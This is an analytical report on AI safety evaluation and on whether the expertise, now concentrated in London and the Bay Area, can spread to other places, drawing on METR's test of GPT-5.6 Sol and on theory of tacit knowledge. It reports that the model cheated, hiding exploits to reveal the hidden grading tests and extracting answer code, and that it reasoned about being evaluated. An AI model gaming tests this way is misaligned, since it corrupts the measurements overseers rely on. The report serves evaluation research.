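# The geographic concentration of AI safety expertise and the prospects for distributed evaluation

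## What it takes to evaluate an AI system

In AI safety, an evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers evaluate their frontier models, the most capable of their time, before and after release, and government institutes and independent groups test many of the same models. A worrying result can lead a company to postpone a release or make the model decline certain requests from the public. The field is young. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, dates the institute's first evaluations to November 2023. Few people do this work well, and most of them live in or near San Francisco and London. Whether evaluation can be established elsewhere depends on what it requires, because some of the requirements can be shared as files, some can be bought, and others take years to build up.

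### One test from start to finish

The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent and published its evaluation in June 2026 (METR, 2026). *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools such as web browsers or code executors, runs in a loop, and works out for itself how to reach a goal.

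Evaluators start by choosing a threat. METR chose loss of control, particularly the possibility that a model might carry out AI research without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for this danger; the top level is "Critical". The choice of threat depends partly on the evaluators' skills. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told TIME in 2024 that her group tested for autonomous action partly because this takes less specialised expertise than testing for biological dangers. Evaluators must also decide what the test measures. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which joins nine countries and the European Union, advises them to define the ability precisely and in advance, because the definition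 limits what anyone may claim from the score.

Evaluators can't test a model by giving it a whole research laboratory to run, so they build tasks that stand in for the real work. METR's are mostly software tasks that take a person between a few minutes and more than a working day. METR (2026) overhauled the collection in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors, or a model could score without solving the problem. That left 228 tasks, 31 of them long enough to take a person eight hours or more. METR uses the human times to measure models. It fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs, and reports the task length at which that chance is one half, called the "50% time horizon". METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates,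 so the scale is least certain at the top, where the newest models fall.

A model by itself is a file of numbers, called weights, set by training. It takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, evaluators add a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. METR used a common design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The agent usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside it.

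*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the scaffold as part of the system being tested, because a restrictive scaffold can lower a capable model's score. METR got some evidence on the size of this effect when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a free framework from the AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria; o3's time horizon was 94 minutes there and 78 minutes under Inspect. METR attributes most of the change in its published figures to new tasks and chance, and only a small share to the switch, but it could not say what in the old scaffold had helped.

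The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, settings and enough computing time. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, and generating several answers to choose the best. The institute cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. OpenAI helped with elicitation in METR's test by supplying a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual restrictions, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold.

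The amount of computation a tester allows can change a model's score. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran up to 12 frontier models on seven sets of tasks. They allowed far more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) than published tests usually do, and between ten and a thousand times as many on the main sets. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, on hard mathematics and on some other sets. With large token budgets, newer models scored higher, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A tester with a small token budget may therefore report a low score for a dangerous model, and the error may grow as models improve. The gains may be smaller in real work, because in many of these runs the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, which is not always available outside a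 test.

After the runs, evaluators read the transcripts, which record step by step what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold.

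Transcripts can also reveal when a test understates a model's ability. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts by agents built on nine models at 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate alone would have counted these as lack of skill. A simple word search can't replace reading the transcripts, because refusals can be worded in many ways. Dubois and colleagues searched a similar set for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed clear refusals that used other words. Researchers at the American government's institute have also found misleading scores, in their case because of cheating. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the institute, published their call for other evaluators to adopt transcript analysis.

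METR then had to use its judgment, because its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how it treated cheating. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data on several of the long tasks that determine the upper end of the curve. METR called none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach the Critical level. That conclusion may well be right, but it depended on experienced people weighing mixed evidence, some of it supplied by the company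 whose model was being tested.

Even a clear test result may not show what a model can do in real conditions. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of an Anthropic model on a simulated company network, where a full takeover takes 32 steps and, by the institute's estimate, 20 hours of human work. The model completed the takeover in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the test setting. Models that recognise a test add to the difficulty, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about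 the evaluation environment.

The last step is the report. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the review was meant only to catch confidential material and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

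### What an evaluator needs

The METR test drew on skilled people, access to the model, computing power, secure facilities and some mandate to act. Together these make up evaluation capacity, and the way a new laboratory could acquire each one differs considerably.

Skilled people take longer to acquire than anything else an evaluation requires. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It needs specialists in machine learning and also in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences. A rich employer can hire such people one at a time, but this only moves them between organisations. The world's supply of skilled evaluators grows only through training and practice.

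An evaluator's access to a model depends on whether its weights are public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and test it without permission. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen done with no company involvement. Open-weight models are worth testing because some are nearly as capable as recent closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed on cybersecurity tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders use it through a connection. Anyone can buy access to the public version of most closed models, but evaluators need the developer's agreement to test a model before its release (pre-deployment access), use a version without restrictions, or see the model's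 raw reasoning. The developer can provide any of these across the world in minutes, but it can also refuse, whatever the evaluator offers to pay.

Computing power is the easiest of the five to buy, although it can be expensive. In the simulated network attack, the AI Security Institute allowed the model 100 million tokens per attempt. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and tokens from the companies, and it discloses this dependence. France's institute has published advice, which the AI Security Institute summarises, on what evaluators should test first when they are short of time, computing power, access and expertise.

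Secure facilities have to contain the agent, which in a cyber test is attacking something, and protect the test material. The AI Security Institute runs cyber tests on virtual machines that separate the agents from the rest of its systems. It described this arrangement in a report on an incident during one of its own exercises, so isolation takes more than buying equipment. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold sensitive details, such as chemical, biological and cyber datasets, which could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. An evaluator can buy machines and locks, but it has to develop routines and earn the confidence of developers and security agencies over time.

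A mandate is the authority to test a system and to have someone act on the result. A government can grant it by law or a developer can concede it by contract, but it cannot be bought or transferred. According to NPR, no law yet requires developers to submit to third-party evaluation. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, five business days to examine its Astra model, but SecureBio received four. Under a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

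### Who evaluates

Developers were still doing much of the testing themselves in November 2026, according to *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Business Standard). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which a company's internal team first assesses what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are sufficient. It says outsiders may confirm the findings, add independence or bring expertise the company lacks.

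Outside the AI companies, evaluators include government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and non-profits such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Apollo Research, another independent group, studies whether models might work covertly against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for assessors with an employee's access inside the companies. Commercial firms such as Irregular sell their skill in a particular field. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes its suite of tests for long chains of cyberattack steps. Universities contribute mostly methods and critics. These groups overlap. The guide to reading transcripts by Dubois and colleagues, for example, has contributors from the British and American institutes, METR, the research organisation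 RAND, a software company and two universities.

### The case for spreading evaluation

The case for distributed evaluation, in which separate bodies in different places test models and can compare or combine their results, runs as follows.

1. A few cities hold most of the expertise.
2. They hold it because part of the expertise is tacit, which is to say that its holders use it but have not put it, or cannot put it, into written instructions, and because specialists gain from one another's presence.
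3. Anyone can copy models, tools and results cheaply.
4. So evaluation can spread without the experts having to move.

The first premise rests on counts, and an objector can ask whom they leave out. The second faces two objections. Some doubt that much of the know-how is tacit, now that institutes publish checklists and guides. Others suspect that evaluators settle near one another mainly to be near the developers and their money. If either objection is right, evaluation would be easier to move than the premise implies, though a need to be near the developers would remain. Closed models, which outsiders cannot copy at all, count against the third premise, as does the test material that evaluators keep secret for good reason.

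The remaining objections are that the conclusion may not follow even if all three premises are true. If part of the skill is tacit, a laboratory may receive every file and still not know how to use them well. If specialists benefit from working side by side, those who work far apart lose that benefit. Two laboratories may also report different results for the same model on the same tasks, in which case the testing has spread but no one can combine the results.

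## How concentrated the expertise is

Whether a few cities hold most of the expertise, and which ones, depends on the measure. Staff numbers suggest London and the San Francisco Bay Area, published papers suggest Pittsburgh and Beijing, and public budgets suggest London alone. Developers' access agreements with outside testers would probably be the best guide to who can examine the newest systems, but companies don't have to disclose them, so any list would be incomplete. There also seems to be no census of evaluators, only counts of broader or related groups, such as people who study AI risk or people who publish safety papers.

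### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, can also measure how concentrated experts are across places. It is the sum of the squares of each place's share of the experts. The index is 1 if one place has all the experts, and 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, if four places have a quarter each. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of places, meaning the number of equal-sized places that would produce the same index. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight, so many places with one or two experts each barely change the result.

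*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The published table gives a region for 211 of the experts.

| Region | Experts | Share | Share squared |
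|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | 43.1% | 0.186 |
| Europe | 76 | 36.0% | 0.130 |
| Asia | 17 | 8.1% | 0.006 |
| Oceania | 15 | 7.1% | 0.005 |
| Middle East | 6 | 2.8% | 0.001 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | 1.4% | 0.000 |
| Africa | 2 | 0.9% | 0.000 |
| Other | 1 | 0.5% | 0.000 |
| Total | 211 | 100% | 0.328 |

The index is about 0.33, so the panel has about three effective regions out of a possible eight. If the 61 experts whose region is unknown were all in North America, the effective number would fall to 2.5, and if they were all in Asia, it would rise to 3.6.

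The result also depends on how large the regions are. Merging two places always raises the index, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. A table of continents can't show whether the 91 North Americans all work in Berkeley or are spread across thirty cities.

A larger problem is that the panel includes only people the research team managed to reach, so its shares may not describe the whole population, which a census would try to count. Saeri and colleagues recruited from their own database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put up a public form, and approached people through professional networks. Of the 826 people invited through the database and nominations, where responses could be tracked, 163 completed the survey.

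The team works at MIT and the University of Queensland, and the panel seems to reflect this. Many panel members are also listed as co-authors. About fifteen authors outside the core team give an MIT affiliation, compared with five at the University of California, Berkeley, which is supposed to be one of the field's centres. The team's Australian base may also explain why the panel has almost as many experts from Oceania as from all of Asia.

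The panel also includes few people who test frontier models for a living. Of the 227 experts whose type of employer is known, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not perfectly represent the expert population, and note that 79% of it came from Europe or North America. The figure of three effective regions therefore describes one team's network of AI risk specialists, and evaluators may be more or less concentrated.

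### Counting staff

An informal count from September 2025 is more relevant here because it lists organisations individually. Its compiler searched the web for AI safety organisations and estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. The compiler found 68 active technical organisations with about 620 people, and another 45 organisations working on policy, governance or advocacy with about 490 people. The compiler's estimate for 2022 was about 400 people in total.

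Only three of the technical organisations are listed under evaluation: the AI Security Institute with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. The institute and Apollo are in London, and METR is in Berkeley. If everyone works at headquarters, London has 69% of these evaluators and Berkeley has 31%. The index is then 0.57, and the effective number of cities is about 1.7.

That number is lower than one would expect from anything else in this field, partly because three organisations with one office each can't occupy more than three cities, however widely the skill has spread. The staff estimates are also rough. The AI Security Institute's own staff figure is at least twice the one in the list, and using 100 for its staff would lower the effective number to 1.5. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

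The list also omits or misclassifies several evaluation groups. It leaves out SecureBio and Irregular, puts Transluce under interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and lists the American government's institute as a governance body with 10 people. Including these groups would make evaluation look less geographically concentrated, since SecureBio and the American institute are based on the East Coast.

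The figures for the developers, on the other hand, look far too low. The technical list has 15 safety staff at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, although developers do much of the testing themselves. Most of the missing people would probably be in San Francisco or London, where these companies have their headquarters. Correcting the list would therefore add a few smaller places, but also many people in the two largest. On balance, the claim about the two cities looks sound for specialist evaluators of frontier models, though no one should quote 1.7 as a measurement.

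The claim is much weaker for AI safety research in general. The 2025 count covers only organisations that present themselves as working on safety, so it omits researchers who do similar work in ordinary computer science departments, which exist nearly everywhere.

### Counting papers

Counts of papers include the university researchers left out above. *AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, counts English-language safety articles published between 2019 and 2024, and ETO publishes the same count for AI research as a whole. An article counts towards a country if at least one author works at an organisation there. The table gives shares for five large producers. Highly cited articles are the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

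| Country | AI safety articles | Highly cited AI safety articles | All AI articles | Highly cited AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% | 14% | 24% |
| China | 12% | 16% | 25% | 33% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| India | 4% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Effective number of countries | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The last row is a rough calculation from the article counts of the ten leading countries in each column. It omits every smaller producer and counts an article with authors in two countries for both. The two results, 4.8 and 4.9, are nearly equal, so safety research is about as concentrated by country as AI research in general. The main difference is which country leads. China publishes far more AI papers than the United States but far fewer on safety.

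The Bay Area is far less prominent when safety articles are counted by institution. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, both in Beijing. Stanford and Berkeley together have 857, less than 2% of the world total. No London institution is in the top ten.

These figures measure a much broader activity than the staff count, so they don't refute it. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model picks out the articles, sometimes wrongly, using a deliberately wide definition that covers safety, security and related concerns. The ten companies with the most safety articles include Bosch, the German engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This may be partly because AI companies and independent evaluators often publish on their own websites instead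 of in journals. A count of papers can therefore include a study of sensor failures in cars and miss METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figures are also unsuitable for tracking change over time. ETO reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. The newer page lists only 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024, even though this period replaces 2018 with 2024, a year with more articles. ETO probably changed its collection or its classifier between the two reports, so the apparent fall in the American share from 30% to 21% may have little to do with changes in the research itself.

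Country figures don't show how concentrated expertise is within countries. The best comparison for that is an older Brookings Institution study of AI in 384 American regions. According to *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between*, a summary of the study, the Bay Area had a quarter of all AI papers, patents and companies. Together with a dozen or so other cities, including New York, Seattle and Austin, it made up two-thirds of the national industry. If those other cities had equal shares, the effective number of cities would be about 13, and unequal shares would make it lower. Another 21 cities had strong university programmes but little commercial activity.

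American AI was thus concentrated, but much less so than the specialist evaluators in the 2025 count. This is partly because an industry with thousands of companies can spread across many more cities than a field with three listed organisations. One new laboratory in a new city would immediately change the geographic distribution of evaluators but barely affect the Brookings figures.

AI looks more concentrated when measured by patents than by papers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures that assign 69.7% of AI patents to China and 14.2% to the United States. Those two shares alone put the effective number of countries below two, compared with nearly five for papers. The choice of measure can therefore support either the claim that AI is concentrated or the claim that it isn't.

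### Money and national readiness

Public funding is easier to locate than people, at least when governments publish it. According to an opinion column in Mint, the AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, and its American counterpart has $10 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the British budget is more than eight times as large. The column also mentions £240 million from the British government in 2025, presumably to cover several years, and calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind.

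Britain ranks above the United States in spending, but American organisations publish nearly five times as many safety articles as British ones. Britain has evidently concentrated its resources in one specialised institution. The spending comparison excludes what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend on testing their own models. London may lead in public money while the Bay Area leads in total, but outsiders cannot confirm this because most of the companies' spending on testing is unpublished.

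Budgets are published for only a few countries, so some researchers have tried to compare national capacity using other public evidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group from Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness, using information available up to the end of August 2026. Eleven countries had what the group considered relatively stable arrangements for safety research and for modelling and quantifying risk. Fewer than 40% (at most nine) had them for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), system-level evaluation and safety audits. Only five had them for limiting risk when a model goes into use.

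Countries had made more progress in writing rules than in testing. In laws and institutions, 51% of the group's ratings were in the two highest grades, against 34% in technical safety and evaluation. According to the group, progress in research and red-teaming was uneven because both rely on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. High-income countries were well ahead overall, and the three poorest countries in the sample were particularly weak in technical work.

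The assessment suggests that nine countries have some ability to test AI, which would spread the expertise well beyond London and Berkeley. But it records only whether arrangements exist, so a country with five testers can receive the same grade as one with five hundred. It also relies on public documents, which favours governments that publish a lot. The World Internet Conference cautions against reading the results as a ranking, or as a judgment on countries outside the sample. The results suggest that several governments have a base to build on, but they don't show how good those governments' testers are.

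### Who is missing from the counts

The most serious gap in the 2025 staff count is probably China. The only clearly Chinese entry among the technical organisations is a group of 10 people at Peking University, less than 2% of the total. Yet Chinese organisations account for 12% of safety papers in English, and ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. A search mainly in English will find organisations with English websites, which tend to be the ones already in contact with people in London and Berkeley.

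The number of missing Chinese researchers depends on how safety is defined. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models, and traced a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. ETO's broader count averages 94 Chinese papers a month for 2019 to 2024. The counts cover different periods, but most of the sixfold gap must come from their different definitions of safety. Concordia's narrower definition is more useful for finding possible evaluators, and its 11 groups suggest that expertise in frontier safety was concentrated within China too.

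China also has evaluation bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, runs a testing platform named Fangsheng. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, its safety tests include gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy has invited Chinese companies to register for a new round. The testing is organised on a national scale, but skill in checking answers for forbidden content may not carry over to hacking exercises or tests for loss of control.

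Other Chinese work is closer to what METR and the AI Security Institute do. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI independently evaluates frontier models for misuse and loss of control on a platform it relaunched in July 2026. Several Chinese teams also examined the agent software OpenClaw after it raised security concerns in China. *AI Safety in China #26* lists a security framework from Tsinghua University and the company Ant Group, an auditing tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute, and a vulnerability that researchers from CAICT and universities in Shanghai and Nanjing found and patched. If the 2025 count missed just 50 evaluators in Beijing, adding them would raise the effective number of cities from 1.7 to 2.7.

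Language and definitions explain less of the gap in Africa and Latin America, which supplied five of the 211 experts in the Delphi table. A team with better contacts there would surely have found more. But Okolo and Raji report that most countries in what they call the Global Majority are also under-represented at the leading AI conferences, and that many of their universities lack advanced computers and specialised teachers. The shortage of evaluators in these regions is probably real, even if the survey exaggerates it.

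The counts can also put people in the wrong place. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses data from the same Georgetown centre, links authors to the country of the institution where they worked at the time, so a Chinese researcher at Stanford counts as American. That is the right choice for finding where people work, but only if they are in the same place as their institution. Staff counts have the same limitation when they assign remote employees to headquarters. If 20 of the 100 evaluators in the 2025 count worked from home, each in a different city, the effective number of cities would again rise from 1.7 to 2.7, but London and Berkeley would still have the other 80.

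## Tacit knowledge: what evaluators know but have not written down

If evaluators could write down everything they know, a new laboratory in Nairobi or Lima could start work from their instructions, and it would matter much less that so many evaluators work in London and Berkeley. The prospects for distributed evaluation therefore depend on how much of the skill is tacit and why. Some evaluators, for example, have not had time to write down what they know.

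### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he observed that cyclists keep their balance by following a rule of physics that hardly any of them could state, and that memorising the rule would not teach anyone to ride. He later stated the general point as "we can know more than we can tell".

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, studied the problem by following laboratory scientists as they tried to repeat one another's experiments. A referee gave his findings Polanyi's label, "tacit knowledge" (Fetz and Collins, 2018, *Cracking the Crystal in STS*). In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided such knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from writing it down.

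Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down but has not. They may be keeping it secret, may not realise it matters, or may assume the reader already knows it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. A physiologist might describe it fully, but a learner would still have to practise. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Cycling through traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what drivers in that city expect of cyclists, and those expectations change. Collins thought this kind was the hardest to write down, since people need further judgement to apply any written rule to a new case.

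### How scientists copied difficult experiments

*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) studied laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Published articles described the device, but Collins reported in *Changing Order* (1985) that everyone who got it to work had obtained a crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact. Nobody succeeded by learning from a "middle man" who had not built one himself. One missing detail was the length of an electrical lead, which affected its inductance, as Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A builder who did not know that the length mattered had no reason to ask about it.

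His second case took much longer. A team at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years that sapphire had an extremely high quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted high-Q mirrors, so laboratories including Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. The Russians reported values up to 4 × 10⁸. Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999.

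The experimenter hangs a small crystal from a thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating, and times how quickly the vibration dies away. Friction at the thread or the clamp drains energy, so mistakes nearly always make the reading too low. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value. The Glasgow group kept trying with a crystal he had left behind. In three weeks they tested 20 combinations of suspension and got no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. The physicist then checked his notebooks and told them it was a poor crystal. They succeeded in June 1999, at the end of another week with him. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian present.

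Some of what the Glasgow group had learned was easy to state. The Russian pumped air out for half as long before each trial run and hung the crystal on a much shorter thread. Other things, such as how much grease the thread needed, were harder to express. The group also learned how long to persist. They had been accepting a value after a morning of similar readings, whereas he would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

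A book by the Russian team did mention the grease, and one of its diagrams showed the short thread, but a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic. Collins thought all of the missing knowledge could in principle be put into words, because the two groups already shared the language of physics. In his later terms, the sapphire knowledge was mostly relational, yet the lack of it delayed competent laboratories for years. Personal contact wasn't strictly necessary, however. In July 1999, an Australian group gave a brief report of an independent replication that used tungsten wire instead of silk.

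MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extended the argument to a whole technology, using the historical record and bomb designers' recollections. They define explicit, or codified, knowledge as information that people can store and transfer by impersonal means, such as documents or computer files (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). The Manhattan Project's physicists had expected to need little beyond explicit knowledge to design a bomb. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

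MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing. By the same reasoning, an evaluation institute that lost its experienced staff would keep its files but might have to rediscover how to use them. The nuclear evidence is harder to interpret than the laser evidence because a weapons programme can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site among the things a country needs.

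### The unwritten skills of evaluators

There seems to be no study of AI evaluators at work comparable to Collins's studies of physicists, so any sorting of their skills into his three kinds is provisional. Somatic knowledge probably matters least, because most evaluators work at keyboards. Biology is the most likely exception, because someone who has spent years at a laboratory bench should be better at judging whether a beginner could carry out a model's instructions by hand.

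The tacit knowledge used in elicitation is mostly relational. In 2024 METR's staff told TIME that they tried to imagine what it was like to be a language model, which they wryly called "model psychology". An evaluator who finds that a model does better with a separate planning step can report this in a sentence. But evaluators don't always know which of their choices helped, and Collins calls such knowledge unrecognised. METR, for example, could not say what in its old test software had helped o3. Evaluators also have to decide when to stop trying. This is closely parallel to the sapphire case, because poor elicitation also produces a low reading with no obvious sign of error.

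Evaluators also have to tell a model's failure from a fault in the test. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. A software fault on the provider's side stopped some of the runs. When those runs were counted as wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst on the harder questions. When they were excluded, the difference was 28 points. Once Starace had found the fault, it was easy to describe and to mark in the data, so knowledge of the fault is relational. But suspecting a fault takes experience of what failures normally look like.

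Evaluators notice that a model recognises a test partly by reading its reasoning. They can list phrases to look for, so this part of the skill is relational too. If a model recognises a test without writing anything about it, there may be no evaluator anywhere who can tell, and in that case moving closer to the experts would not help. Making a test hard to recognise is a different skill with a larger collective part. The files and emails in a simulated company have to resemble those of a real one, and people who have worked in such offices will notice mistakes they would never have thought to list. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives informal workarounds and time pressure as examples of workplace knowledge that evaluators typically have to get from people directly.

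Judging a transcript may be the technical skill that depends most on colleagues. Even with a written definition of cheating like METR's, when a model finds a shortcut that the task's author never considered, someone has to decide whether the author would have forbidden it. Evaluators can compare the case with earlier ones and debate it with colleagues, which gradually produces a shared standard that is fuller than the written one. These decisions can matter a great deal, since METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how cheating was treated.

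The choice of threats is also largely collective. It depends on what attackers want, what companies are about to release and which findings an official would act on, and all of these change. Evaluators can publish their reasons for choosing a threat, and a distant laboratory can adopt the same list, but the laboratory would have more trouble noticing that the list had gone out of date.

### How much elicitation changes a score

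METR (2024) measured how much elicitation improved GPT-4 models. It ran a series of agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as setting up a web server or answering questions with the help of a browser. With a simple scaffold, the original GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict text, succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions and act as an assistant, succeeded on about 30%. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points, roughly as much as its best agent gained when METR switched it from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

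METR then tried to improve on the released version by giving the agent better prompts and more tools. It also had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to about 38%, a gain of eight percentage points that was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's training thus accounted for 26 of the 34 points, and the outside evaluators' work for the rest. If that ratio were typical, access to a well-trained model would matter much more than the evaluators' skill. METR cautioned that its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where a developer may have left more room for improvement, and that it lacked full access to the weights. It also found that two publicly available agent designs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software, did noticeably worse than its own simplest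 agent on the same model. Using an unsuitable agent therefore lowered performance a good deal, even though expert work on a competent one added little.

The results in Starace are newer and suggest a larger effect for some models. Besides ReAct, the study used a scaffold that writes a full plan before acting and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The largest difference was 28 points, for Opus 4.7. For GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold changed the score by only about four points on the easier questions and six on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

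No single scaffold was best throughout. On the harder questions, the three-role design beat ReAct for the Anthropic models but not for Google's or OpenAI's, and the plan-first design gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both its highest accuracy and its lowest cost. An evaluator whose experience came from one company's models could therefore choose a poor scaffold for another's. Part of the measured effect may come from tools, because the ReAct agent searched the web differently from the other two. The study also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which an evaluator trying to measure a model's full ability would not do.

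Starace cites other work with mixed implications. Pimpale and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. But in a 2026 study with more than 62,000 observations, Gringras found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. Elicitation skill seems to matter more for measuring what a model can do than for measuring how it behaves in an ordinary exchange.

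### What employers say about research taste

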